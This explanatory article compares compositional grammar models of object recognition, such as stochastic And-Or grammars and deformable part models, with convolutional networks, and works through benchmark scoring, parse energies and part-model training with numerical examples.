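# Why compositional grammar models of vision lost to deep networks, and what this means for AI designed to be interpretable

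## What are compositional vision models and convolutional networks?

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision for naming and locating things in photographs. Its two standard tasks are image classification and object detection. In classification, a program names what is in a photograph, such as a bicycle. In detection, it must also draw a box around every bicycle. Detection is harder because a road and a rider make "bicycle" a good guess but don't show where the box should go.

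From the 1970s to about 2013, many researchers approached these tasks with compositional models, which describe an object as a set of parts with explicit relations between them. Those parts may have parts of their own. Convolutional networks, which learn almost everything from labelled examples, then displaced compositional models within about two years. A person could inspect a compositional model and see, at least roughly, what it had found and where. Many people now want AI systems in general to be open to inspection in this way, so the defeat of compositional models is a test case for whether interpretable designs can compete with less interpretable ones.

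Both approaches have to deal with the fact that members of one category can look very different. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) attributes this to changes in lighting and viewpoint as well as differences between the objects themselves. It gives the example of bicycles, which include mountain bikes, tandems and penny-farthings and can be photographed from different angles. A bicycle looks like two circles joined by a frame from the side, but like a thin upright bar with handlebars across the top from the front. The computer receives each image only as a grid of numbers, which in an ordinary greyscale image range from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Nearly all of the numbers for the same bicycle change when a cloud covers the sun.

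### Features, templates and parts

The usual first step is to replace the raw numbers with features, which are measurements of small patches that stay fairly stable when the light changes or the object shifts a little. The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, was the leading choice in detection for several years. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005). HOG divides the image into small cells, often eight pixels square. It adds up the edges running in each direction within a cell, then adjusts the totals for the contrast of the surrounding area. A cell at the bottom of a bicycle wheel gets a high total for horizontal edges, and one at the front of the wheel gets a high total for vertical edges. Dalal and Triggs designed this procedure by hand, and training does not change it.

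A template is a grid of weights laid over the features. To score a window of the image, the program multiplies each feature value by the matching weight and adds up the results:

score = β · Φ(x)

Here x specifies the position and size of a window in the image, Φ(x) is the list of feature values inside that window, and β is the list of weights. A bicycle template would have large weights where a side view usually has rims and frame tubes. A sliding-window detector computes the score at closely spaced positions and at many sizes, and reports a bicycle wherever the score passes a threshold.

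A single template is rigid, so it can fail to match a bicycle when the cyclist lifts the front wheel off the ground. The deformable part model, or DPM, gives the wheel its own small template and lets it move, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the usual place. Researchers describe the parts as attached by springs. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) shows a side-view bicycle model stretching to fit a wheelie. Stretching can't turn a side view into a front view, so the system has a second set of templates for bicycles seen head-on. The model adds the scores of the whole-object template and the parts, then subtracts the penalty for stretching the springs.

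Grammar models go further. A bicycle consists of wheels, pedals and a frame, and a wheel consists of a rim, spokes and a hub. Some pieces also come in alternative versions, such as straight or dropped handlebars. A stochastic image grammar expresses these facts as rules with probabilities, often in an And-Or graph, which records which pieces must occur together and which are alternatives. Tang's *Compositionality in Computer Vision* gives the main reasons for this approach. Pieces are easier to model than whole objects because they vary less. Known relations between pieces help when training examples are few or when something hides half the object. The resulting analysis labels each piece, so a person can check it. The same wheel model could also be used for bicycles and motorbikes. Felzenszwalb and his co-authors considered grammars their ultimate goal and the DPM a step towards it.

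In all of these systems, people decide the form of the description, and training only fits the numbers inside it. How much people decide varies a good deal. The DPM's designers fixed the features, the number of parts (eight in their experiments) and the arrangement of the springs, but they did not specify what the parts were. Their training images were marked only with a box around each whole object, so each part's position was a latent variable, a quantity that the program had to infer. A DPM part therefore need not correspond to anything with a name. Felzenszwalb and colleagues explain that labelling parts is slow and that often nobody can say what the right parts are, as with a sofa.

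### Learning every layer

A convolutional network (CNN) starts from the pixels and has no hand-designed features. Its basic operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. For example, a 3×3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the result is 0. Over a patch whose rows all read 10, 10, 200, each row contributes 190 and the result is 570, so this filter detects vertical edges with dark on the left. A layer applies many such filters and typically sets negative results to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to these outputs, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as a curve, and higher layers respond to larger and more specific patterns.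 Between some layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes later responses depend less on a pattern's exact position.

Nobody chooses the weights. They start as small random numbers, and the network's first guesses are worthless. For each training image the program measures the error with a single number, commonly −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a photograph of a bicycle gets p = 0.1, the error is about 2.3, and at p = 0.6 it is about 0.5. The chain rule of calculus then yields, for every weight w in every layer, the rate at which the error E would change if that weight changed. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

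w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The constant η sets the step size. The program repeats this many times over the whole training set. Researchers call the procedure end-to-end training because it adjusts all the layers together, from pixels to final answer, using one error measure. AlexNet, the network that made the method famous, has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012).

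The two approaches are similar in some ways. Sliding a DPM's wheel template over HOG features is the same multiply-and-add operation as a convolution, and a CNN also builds large patterns out of small ones. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a 2019 article in the online magazine The Gradient, Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu reject the idea that this makes CNNs compositional. By their definition, a compositional model makes its structures and substructures explicit. A CNN may have filters that respond to wheels, but it has no explicit record that a wheel is part of a bicycle.

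### The contests and their scores

The results of two annual contests showed which approach was ahead. In each, the organisers supplied labelled photographs for training and a separate set for testing, and in most years they kept the test labels secret.

The older benchmark was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or VOC, which ran from 2005 to 2012. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe it as the accepted benchmark for detection. It covered twenty everyday categories, including bicycle, sofa, sheep and person. In 2012, competitors had 11,540 photographs for training and tuning, with boxes around 31,561 objects. Bicycles appeared in 552 of the photographs.

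The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. Its 2012 edition had 1,000 categories and 1,431,167 labelled images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). This was far more than a small team could label, so the organisers hired workers over the internet. Classification was the main task at first, and a detection task with 200 categories followed in 2013.

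ImageNet classification uses top-5 error, the percentage of images for which the official label is not among a program's five best answers. The organisers gave each image only one label to save money, even when the photograph showed several things, so a program could correctly name an object in the picture and still not match the label. Allowing five answers makes this less likely to count as an error. For example, if a photograph of a strawberry and an apple is labelled "strawberry", a program that answers "apple" first and "strawberry" second is right under top-5 scoring but wrong under top-1, which counts only the first answer.

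Detection needs a more elaborate score, because a detector can miss objects or report objects that are not there. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, sets out VOC's rule that a detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is more than half of the total area they cover. If two boxes 100 pixels square are offset sideways by 25 pixels, they share 7,500 of the 12,500 square pixels they cover, or 60%, and the detection counts. If the offset is 40 pixels, they share 43%, and the detection fails. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm.

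The detector also attaches a confidence to each box, which puts its boxes in order. Going down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Suppose the test photographs contain four bicycles and a detector returns five boxes:

| Box, by confidence | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
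| 2 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | second box on the first bicycle | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | a pram | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) combines the two columns. In this example, it is the average of the precision at each point where the detector found a real bicycle, with a zero for the bicycle it never found: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. Before 2010, VOC sampled the curve at eleven fixed levels of recall, which would give 68% here, so old and new scores differ slightly. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP scores for all categories. A detector with an AP of 69% on bicycles, 60% on cars and 21% on birds has an mAP of 50%. A higher AP or mAP is better, as is a lower top-5 error.

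Neither score depends on whether a program finds the wheels. VOC did have a side contest for locating people's heads, hands and feet, but Everingham and colleagues report that it never became popular and that nobody entered the complete version in 2012. A model that correctly divided a bicycle into parts benefited only to the extent that doing so improved the box.

### Readable models and competitive models

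Interpretability by design means constraining a model's structure or its training so that people can understand how it works. A part model is an example, since every detection comes with the positions of the parts that produced it. If the detector mistakes a pram for a bicycle, an engineer can see where it placed each part and how well each one matched.

Post-hoc interpretability means training a model without such constraints and then trying to explain it. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe early work of this kind on CNNs. Researchers looked at which images made particular filters respond, and found that some filters in object-recognition networks roughly matched parts of objects. Yuille and Liu found the studies encouraging but "fairly impressionistic".

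In their Gradient article, Yuille and his co-author call compositional models interpretable and deep networks black boxes, and they expect errors in compositional models to be easier to diagnose. Yuille had spent years building such models, so this is an advocate's view, though they also concede that learning the building blocks and the grammar is hard.

A readable model is competitive if it is as capable as an opaque one and needs similar computation. A readable detector would not be competitive if it matched a CNN's mAP but needed a hundred times the computation, or if it needed little computation but scored twenty points lower. The extra computation or lost capability is the model's interpretability penalty.

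### Timeline

- **1973:** Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager introduced pictorial structures, which represent an object as parts joined by springs.
- **1970s:** King-Sun Fu developed syntactic pattern recognition, which analyses pictures with grammars, much as a linguist analyses sentences. VisionBib's *King Sun Fu Pattern Recognition Papers* lists his article on stochastic languages for picture analysis under December 1973.
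- **1970s:** Ulf Grenander founded pattern theory. Mumford (1995), in *The Statistical Description of Visual Signals*, explains it as the statistical study of signals that have a pattern but arrive noisy and distorted.
- **1987:** The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise objects by their components.
- **1997:** Elie Bienenstock, Stuart Geman and Daniel Potter published a compositional account of object recognition.
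- **2006:** Zhu and Mumford (2007), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, a work in a journal volume for 2006, proposed one grammar to cover everything from whole scenes down to pixels.
- **2008:** The first DPM paper appeared, by Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan (2008), in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*.
- **2012:** AlexNet won the ImageNet classification contest. Until then, Yuille and Liu recall, the computer vision community had been fairly sceptical of deep networks.

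## How does a stochastic grammar describe and parse an image?

A program parses a photograph with a stochastic grammar by dividing the scene into objects, the objects into parts and the parts into smaller parts, using probabilities to choose among the possible divisions. Zhu and Mumford proposed a general plan for this and presented it as a revival. Researchers had tried to parse images in the 1960s and 1970s, some of them with only 64K of memory, but the field then neglected the idea for about 25 years. Zhu and Mumford attribute this neglect to three obstacles: the early programs contained too little knowledge of what objects look like, the search for a parse took too much computation, and nobody could reliably turn raw pixels into the symbols the rules operated on.

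Their plan has four objectives. First, one notation should work at every level, and an object category should be the set of all arrangements its rules can produce. Second, the same parsing procedure should work at every node, so that a system can grow to thousands of categories without new code for each. Third, training should take only 20 to 100 examples per category, because a program that has the parts can recombine them into objects it has never seen. Fourth, a dictionary of small image pieces should connect pixels to symbols.

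The dictionary contains edges, bars, corners and T-shaped junctions, and each piece has marked points where it can join others. In one photograph of 300 × 240 pixels, 427 of these pieces cover about a quarter of the area, and a few texture statistics describe the rest. The description takes about 0.04 bytes per pixel, compared with one byte per pixel for a raw greyscale image. A program can redraw a similar-looking picture from it.

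### Nodes, links and parse graphs

An And-Or graph has three kinds of node. An And-node lists parts that must occur together, such as a clock's frame, hands and numerals. An Or-node lists alternatives, such as Arabic or Roman numerals. A terminal node is a piece the program matches directly against the image without dividing it further. Unlike the parse of a sentence, which always ends at words, the parse of an image can stop at any level. A nearby car divides into doors and wheels, while a distant one is a single small patch, so Zhu and Mumford allow any part or object to be terminal when it is too small to show detail.

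The graph also has horizontal links, which record relations between nodes. These are needed because a list of parts alone would also fit a heap of clock parts on a workbench. Links between small pieces specify which ends join. Links between parts describe geometry, such as two clock hands sharing a hinge or two rings sharing a centre. Links between whole objects can record that a table supports a cup or that a person is riding a bicycle.

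The And-Or graph covers every clock the grammar allows. To describe one clock in one image, the program builds a parse graph, which records the single choice made at each Or-node it reached and the positions and relations of the parts it found. *Learning AND-OR Templates for Professional Photograph Parsing and Guidance* (2024) still uses this notation, giving each object in a photograph an And-Or graph and combining these into a template for the whole scene.

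Take a simplified version of Zhu and Mumford's clock grammar, with invented frequencies:

- Clock → frame and hands and numerals
- Frame → round (0.8) or square (0.2)
- Hands → two (0.7) or three (0.3)
- Numerals → Arabic (0.4) or Roman (0.4) or none (0.2)

These seven alternatives yield 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 types of clock. If each hand can also be plain or pointed, a pair of hands comes in 4 versions and a set of three in 8. That makes 12 versions of the hands, and the total rises to 2 × 12 × 3 = 72. The number of configurations grows faster in deeper grammars. Zhu and Mumford draw one with 81 terminal nodes that generates 3¹², or 531,441, configurations. The main attraction of a grammar is that a small set of reusable pieces covers far more objects than anyone could photograph.

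### The energy of a parse

The probability of a parse graph, pg, depends on its energy E, which is a sum of penalties:

p(pg) = exp(−E(pg)) / Z

E(pg) = Σ λ(Or-choices) + Σ λ(pieces) + Σ λ(relations)

Each λ is a penalty that the program learns from examples, and a parse with lower energy is more probable. The first sum covers the choices at Or-nodes, where the penalty for a choice is −ln of its frequency. Choosing two hands, which has a frequency of 0.7, adds 0.36 to the energy, and choosing three, which has a frequency of 0.3, adds 1.20. The second sum covers the size, shape and appearance of the individual pieces, and the third covers the relations between them.

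Suppose a photograph shows a round clock with two hands, Roman numerals and a scratch across the glass. In parse A, the scratch is background. In parse B, it is a third hand, although it misses the centre of the dial. With invented penalties for the pieces and relations, the energies might be:

| Penalty | Parse A: two hands | Parse B: three hands |
|---|---|---|
| Or-choices | 1.50 | 2.34 |
| Pieces | 0.60 | 0.90 |
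| Relations | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Total energy | 2.30 | 5.44 |

The difference is 3.14, so the grammar makes parse A about e^3.14, or 23, times as probable as parse B before the program uses the pixels. If the scratch looks so much like a hand that the image is five times as probable under parse B, parse A is still more than four times as probable overall. Without the relation penalties, parse A would start out only about three times as probable, so the same pixels would make parse B more probable and the program would label the scratch a hand.

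Z is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(−E) over every parse graph that the grammar allows. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only penalties were those for the Or-choices, Z would equal 1 here, because exp(−E) would be a product of frequencies, and these products already add up to 1 across the twelve types of clock. The other penalties change that sum. Z is the same for both parses, so it cancels when the program compares them. Training has to account for Z, because changing any penalty changes it, and nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic grammar. If four parts can each occupy 1,000 positions, a single type of clock has 10¹² arrangements to sum over.

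### Learning the penalties and the rules

The penalties for Or-choices require only counting. If 70 of 100 training clocks have two hands, the frequency is 0.7. For the relations, Zhu and Mumford get round the problem of Z by sampling. The program generates random clocks from the current grammar and compares their statistics with those of the real clocks. It picks the relation that differs most and adjusts the penalty for each possible value of that relation:

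change in λ = η × (frequency in generated clocks − frequency in real clocks)

As before, η sets the step size. If the hands miss the centre in 60% of generated clocks but only 2% of real ones, the penalty for missing the centre goes up. In the experiment Zhu and Mumford describe, the first generated clocks had the right parts in jumbled positions. The program then matched the relative positions and sizes of the parts, the hinge between the hands and the containment of one part in another, and the drawings gradually came to look like clocks.

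Zhu and Mumford report that Lin and colleagues added the generated objects to the real training examples in a test with 33 object categories and improved recognition by 15%. This is the best evidence in Zhu and Mumford's paper that recombining parts helps a program recognize objects it has not seen.

All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the nodes. Zhu and Mumford knew of no significant work on discovering them automatically, and they relied on people to define most of the structure, helped by a full-time team that divided images into labelled parts. They also doubted that statistics alone could ever determine the right parts, since those depend on what the vision system is for.

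Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu (2013), in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, tried to learn the rules as well. Their program starts with a grammar that simply memorises the training set, with one top-level alternative for each example. It then adds fragments, each consisting of an And-node with several Or-nodes beneath it. A fragment whose Or-nodes have 3, 2 and 4 alternatives covers 24 combinations, including some that may be missing from the training data. The program scores a grammar G on the training examples x₁, x₂, … as follows:

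P(G | examples) ∝ exp(−α × size of G) × P(x₁ | G) × P(x₂ | G) × …

The constant α sets how heavily the score penalises a grammar's size. The memorised grammar fits the training examples as well as possible, but it gets a poor score because it is huge. Adding a fragment improves the score if it shortens the description of many examples without making them much less probable. The program keeps adding the best fragment it can find until no fragment it finds improves the score.

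Tu and colleagues tested this on 320 images of bear, cat, cow and wolf faces, after converting each image into a set of standard small patterns. They measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability that a grammar assigns to an image held out from training, so lower is better. Their grammars scored 67.5, against 129.4 for an earlier method by Si and Zhu, which means new faces were nearly twice as probable under the new grammars. That is a large gain, but perplexity does not measure whether a program can find a bear in a cluttered photograph, and the procedure does not name the nodes it learns.

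### Parsing upwards from pixels and downwards from rules

To interpret an image I, the program looks for the parse graph with the highest posterior probability:

p(pg | I) ∝ p(I | pg) × p(pg)

The first factor measures how well the parse explains the pixels, and the second comes from the grammar. There are too many parse graphs to try them all, so Zhu and Mumford combine two kinds of step. In a bottom-up step, the program proposes candidates from the image, either by running a detector for a whole object, such as a face, or by joining parts it has already found. In a top-down step, it checks a candidate against the pixels and uses the grammar to predict any missing parts. In the simplest version, it repeatedly accepts the most promising candidate, lowers the weights of competing candidates that overlap with it, and stops when no remaining candidate is good enough.

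In one example, a circle detector finds the two wheels of a partly hidden bicycle. Either wheel could be the front one, so the program proposes frames facing both ways and keeps the one that best matches the edges in the photograph. It then uses the grammar to fill in plausible guesses for the hidden seat and handlebars.

The clearest complete system of this kind is a grammar of rectangles by Han and Zhu (2009), in *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar*. It is for man-made scenes such as kitchens and buildings, and its only terminal node is a flat rectangle seen in perspective. There are six production rules:

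1. A scene consists of some number of objects.
2. An object can be a single rectangle.
3. It can be a row of rectangles.
4. It can be a grid of rectangles.
5. It can be one rectangle inside another.
6. It can be three rectangles that form a box.

The rules can apply repeatedly, so a row may consist of framed windows, each with one rectangle inside another. The rules also include equations that relate the parts geometrically. A rectangle in perspective takes eight numbers to describe, so three separate ones take 24. If the three form a row and the program has the outline of the whole row, only four numbers remain free. So once the program has found two windows that belong to a row, it can predict roughly where a third would be.

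Han and Zhu's program first finds straight edges and assembles them into many candidate rectangles. It accepts the best of these and then uses the grammar's rules to predict others. A typical parse graph has about 20 nodes in three layers. Parsing a 640 × 480 pixel image took about three minutes, including two for the first stage. In one photograph of a building, the rule for rows recovered faint windows that the program missed when it used the edges alone. The row and grid rules also produced some rectangles that were not in the image. The program never withdraws an accepted rectangle, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the parse. Han and Zhu also set some of the probabilities and the stopping thresholds by hand.

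An earlier version of this system is the first of three case studies in Zhu and Mumford's paper, and the only one with a measured comparison. On 25 images in which people had marked the rectangles, the full method found many more rectangles than bottom-up detection alone, at the same rate of false alarms. This shows that the grammar helped, but the method was compared only with a version of itself without the grammar.

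The second case study is about clothing. The researchers photographed 50 seated students against a plain background, had an artist sketch them, and built an And-Or graph by hand from the sketched collars, sleeves, hands and shoes. The program could then draw new photographs of people in the artist's style. Zhu and Mumford show three results and give no error rate. The third case study covers clocks, bicycles, computers, cups and teapots, again with examples only. A later paper on image structure, *Towards Visual Syntactical Understanding* (2024), criticizes the early grammars for mostly using simple primitives and simplistic data. The case studies support this criticism. They show that a program can parse some images this way, but not how well it would have done on VOC's twenty categories.

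### Why images are harder to parse than sentences

Suppose a grammar has the rule that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. To apply it, a program only has to decide where the noun phrase stops, and in a sentence of ten words there are nine possible places. The standard CYK algorithm finds the best parse of every run of consecutive words, starting with the shortest, and reuses the stored results to parse longer ones. Ten words contain only 55 such runs, and the total work grows with the cube of the sentence's length.

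An image region has no left-to-right order, and its parts can have any shape, so even ten pixels can be divided between a part B and a part C in 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 ways. For 100 pixels the number is about 10³⁰. Most of these divisions produce meaningless specks, but the number of sensible ones also grows exponentially. Storing the best parse of every region doesn't solve the problem, because the number of regions grows exponentially too. Friesen and Domingos (2018), in *Submodular Field Grammars*, argue that this is why earlier image grammars accepted such severe restrictions.

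One common restriction is to divide rectangles only with straight horizontal or vertical cuts. A region of 100 × 100 pixels then has 198 possible cuts, but hardly any real objects have parts divided by such straight lines. Another is to consider only the parts that a detector or a rule proposes, as Han and Zhu did. This makes the search manageable, but the parse cannot include any part that was not proposed.

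Repeated parts can produce even more parses. Suppose the visible coat of a cheetah consists of ten patches, and a rule adds one patch at a time. Patches, unlike words, have no fixed order, so the same coat can have up to 10! = 3,628,800 parses instead of one. Zhu and Mumford avoid rules of this kind and group all the patches in a single step.

Friesen and Domingos found a way to keep parts of arbitrary shape. Each rule in their grammar gives every pixel one penalty for belonging to part B and another for belonging to part C, and adds a penalty wherever two neighbouring pixels belong to different parts. When the penalties favour putting neighbours in the same part, a condition called submodularity, a graph-cut algorithm can find the division with the lowest total penalty among all 2ⁿ divisions of n pixels. In practice its running time grows almost in proportion to n. Their program combines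 many such divisions into a complete parse. It may not find the best parse overall, and it works only for grammars in which no part can contain another part of its own type. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of levels in the grammar, while the running times of two standard methods grew exponentially.

They also measured the share of pixels the program labelled correctly in 143 test images of outdoor scenes. A convolutional network called DeepLab scored 87.77% on its own and 87.93% with a simple rule that favours giving neighbouring pixels the same label. Adding a grammar to the network raised the score to 90.03%, which removed almost a fifth of the network's errors. However, the program did not learn these grammars. Friesen and Domingos generated one for each test image, partly from that image's correct label regions, and restricted the competing methods' labels in a similar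 way. The result is good evidence that scenes have a part structure worth using, but it does not show whether a program could discover that structure itself. The remedy also came six years after AlexNet and depended on a convolutional network to interpret the pixels.

### Overlapping parts and shared parts

Zhu and Mumford simplify the search by assuming that parts do not overlap. This assumption is awkward even for a square, which is both two pairs of parallel lines and four corners. Stuart Geman and his colleagues made overlap central to their composition systems. According to Zhu and Mumford, these systems use the features of the overlap to compute how strongly two parts belong together.

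A simple measure of such binding compares how often two parts occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

binding = log₂ [p(A and B) / (p(A) × p(B))]

If two lines each appear in 1% of image patches, they should coincide by chance in 0.01% of patches. If they actually coincide in 0.16%, that is 16 times the chance rate, a binding of 4 bits, so the pair is a good candidate for a larger part. Geman's group applied composition systems to handwritten capital letters and to licence plates.

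Part sharing, which is distinct from overlap, lets a program use one leg detector for cows, horses and yaks instead of searching for legs separately for each animal. *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing* (Yuille and Mottaghi, 2015) calculates how much computation this saves. In the model, objects have H levels, and every part consists of r parts from the level below. A dictionary lists the Mₕ different parts at level h. The number of possible positions shrinks by a factor of q at each higher level, so positions become coarser. The top level only needs to record roughly where the horse is, because the lower levels record where its legs are.

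The costs, in units of the number of image positions times the number of ways to arrange a part's subparts, are:

without sharing: M_H × Σ rᴴ⁻ʰ qʰ

with sharing: Σ Mₕ qʰ

Both sums run from h = 1 to H. In an example with r = 3, q = 1/4 and four levels, the dictionaries have 4, 16, 64 and 256 entries, and the last 256 are whole objects. Searching for each object separately takes 1,885 units, and sharing reduces this to 4. Adding a fifth level quadruples the number of objects to 1,024, which raises the separate search to 22,621 units but the shared search to only 5.

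The saving depends on having few small parts and many objects. If the dictionaries shrink towards the top so that Mₕ = rᴴ⁻ʰ, sharing saves nothing on an ordinary serial computer. Yuille and Mottaghi think this could happen if the small parts had to capture the full variety of local appearance, such as different kinds of fur, and not just edges and bars. Parallel hardware would still be fast, but it would need an exponential number of processing units. In dictionaries learned from real images, the number of parts rose over the lower levels and then fell, and sharing did reduce the amount of computation.

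The model describes a part by its position rather than by the exact set of pixels it covers, which avoids the explosion in the number of regions and allows the search to be exact. Yuille and Mottaghi point out that the resulting system looks much like a convolutional network, with a grid of detectors at each level. Between levels, however, a convolutional network takes the strongest nearby response for each feature separately, whereas their model chooses the positions of all the subparts jointly and so can locate each one.

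The analysis takes the dictionary as given. The learned dictionaries came from a clustering procedure. It grouped parts that often occurred together in a regular arrangement, made each group a new part, and repeated this level by level until it found no new groups.

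## How did deformable part models make part structure work in practice?

The part models that did best in the VOC contests were much simpler than the grammars of Zhu and Mumford. A deformable part model has a single level of parts connected by a fixed arrangement of springs, and the only choice it allows is among a few complete templates for different views. This simplicity lets a program find the best placement of all the parts without trying every combination, and learn the parts from boxes around whole objects.

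### Parts joined by springs

The DPM descends from pictorial structures, which Fischler and Elschlager introduced in 1973. A pictorial structure of a face might have parts for the eyes, nose and mouth, with springs between some of them. To match it to a photograph, a program looks for the part locations l₁, l₂, … with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ mᵢ(lᵢ) + Σ dᵢⱼ(lᵢ, lⱼ)

The first sum measures how badly each part matches the image at its location, and the second measures how far each spring stretches. Most other part-based methods first narrowed down where each part could be, then evaluated the arrangement. This method evaluates appearance and arrangement together. As Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher point out in *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*, this can reveal a whole body even when a lower leg or an upper arm would be hard to find on its own.

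For decades few people used the idea. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, in *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures*, attribute this partly to the difficulty of the search. If springs can join any parts in any way, finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time. They therefore required the springs to form a tree, with no closed loops. In a model of a body, the program can then start at the forearm and record its best position, with a score, for every possible position of the upper arm. After that, it can treat the arm as one piece when attaching it to the torso.

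For n parts with h possible positions each, this takes about n × h² steps, which is still far too many when h is in the hundreds of thousands. A second restriction, on the shape of the springs, reduces the number of steps to about n × h, and the DPM uses the same trick.

Speed alone did not make part models competitive. In 2008, Felzenszwalb and colleagues acknowledged that on difficult datasets part models often lost to rigid templates, and even to "bags of features", which count the local patterns in an image and ignore where they are.

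### The score of a placement

In a DPM, every spring connects a part to the root, a template for the whole object. The complete score, as Felzenszwalb and colleagues defined it in 2010, is:

score = Σ Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − Σ dᵢ · (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dxᵢ², dyᵢ²) + b

The first sum runs over the root (i = 0) and the n parts. Fᵢ is a template, called a filter in the DPM literature, and φ(pᵢ) is the list of HOG features beneath it at position pᵢ. The part filters use features at twice the root filter's resolution. In a model of a face, the root might capture the outline while the parts capture the eyes and mouth.

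The second sum covers only the parts. It penalizes each one for its displacement, dxᵢ across and dyᵢ down, from its usual place, the anchor. Training sets the four numbers in dᵢ, which weight the penalty. If they are (0, 0, 1, 1), the penalty is the squared distance, and larger numbers make a stiffer spring. The bias b makes the scores of different templates comparable, so the program can choose between, say, a side view and a front view.

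Consider one part of a bicycle model, a front wheel, that can slide along a line of seven positions. Its anchor is position 4 and the charge is dx². The filter responses are invented:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Displacement charge | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Net contribution | 0 | −1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −8 |

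The best placement is position 3. Position 1 looks more like a wheel, but it is too far from the anchor. If the root's response is 5 and the bias is −8, the total score is 5 + 6 − 8 = 3, compared with 1 for a rigid model that keeps the wheel at its anchor. With a looser spring, where the penalty is only 0.2 × dx², position 1 would score higher than position 3, 7.2 to 6.8. The best placement therefore depends on the stiffness as well as the filter, and the program has to learn both.

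### Finding the best placement

Once the root has a position, the parts do not affect one another, so the program can place each one separately. With eight parts and 1,000 possible positions for each, it checks 8,000 positions instead of 10²⁴ arrangements.

It still has to do this for every position of the root, and the anchors move with the root. With k positions, checking every placement against every anchor takes k² steps per part. A typical VOC image has around 250,000 positions across all sizes, so k² is about 62 billion.

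The generalised distance transform avoids nearly all of this work. Picture each filter response as the peak of a hill that falls away with the square of the distance. The best net contribution for a given anchor is then the height of the tallest hill at that point. For the wheel, the results are:

| Anchor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best net contribution | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
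| Best position for the wheel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only three of the seven hills are the tallest anywhere on the line. The hill at position 1 is the tallest up to 2.5, the hill at position 3 from there to about 4.8, and the hill at position 6 for the rest.

*Distance Transforms of Sampled Functions* (Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, 2012) shows how to find these boundaries in one sweep. (The paper works with costs, so its hills are upside down.) All the hills have the same shape, so any two cross exactly once. The program adds them from left to right and calculates where each new hill overtakes the previous one. If that point is to the left of where the previous hill becomes the tallest, the previous hill is never the tallest, and the program deletes it. The program adds each hill once and deletes it at most once, so the work grows in proportion to k.

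Images have two dimensions, but the penalties for dx and dy are separate terms, so the program can sweep every column and then every row. This is why the DPM needs quadratic springs. With them, letting the parts move takes little more computation than matching each filter to the image separately. Felzenszwalb and colleagues' system took about two seconds per image on an eight-core desktop, and a later version that discarded weak candidates early was about ten times as fast.

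### Learning parts from boxes

To learn without labelled parts, the DPM uses an extension of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for fitting the weights of a template. Training minimises:

L(β) = ½‖β‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Here β is the list of all the weights in the model, including those for the springs. For each training window xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 if it contains the object and −1 if it is background, and f(xᵢ) is its score. An object window that scores at least 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one that scores 0.3 adds 0.7. A background window should score −1 or less, so one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between that term and the sum.

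In an ordinary SVM, f(x) is a single weighted sum. In a latent SVM, it is the score of the best placement, which depends on the weights that the program is trying to learn. The program gets round this by alternating between two steps:

1. It keeps the weights fixed and finds the best placement of the root and parts on each marked object. The root must overlap the marked box by at least 50%, but it need not match it exactly.
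2. It keeps those placements fixed and refits all the weights.

In the second step, the program fixes the part placements only for the real objects. A background window has to score low wherever the parts go, so the program must keep considering every placement there. If it fixed one, it could lower that placement's score and leave others high. Fixing only the object placements also makes the refitting problem convex, so the program can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

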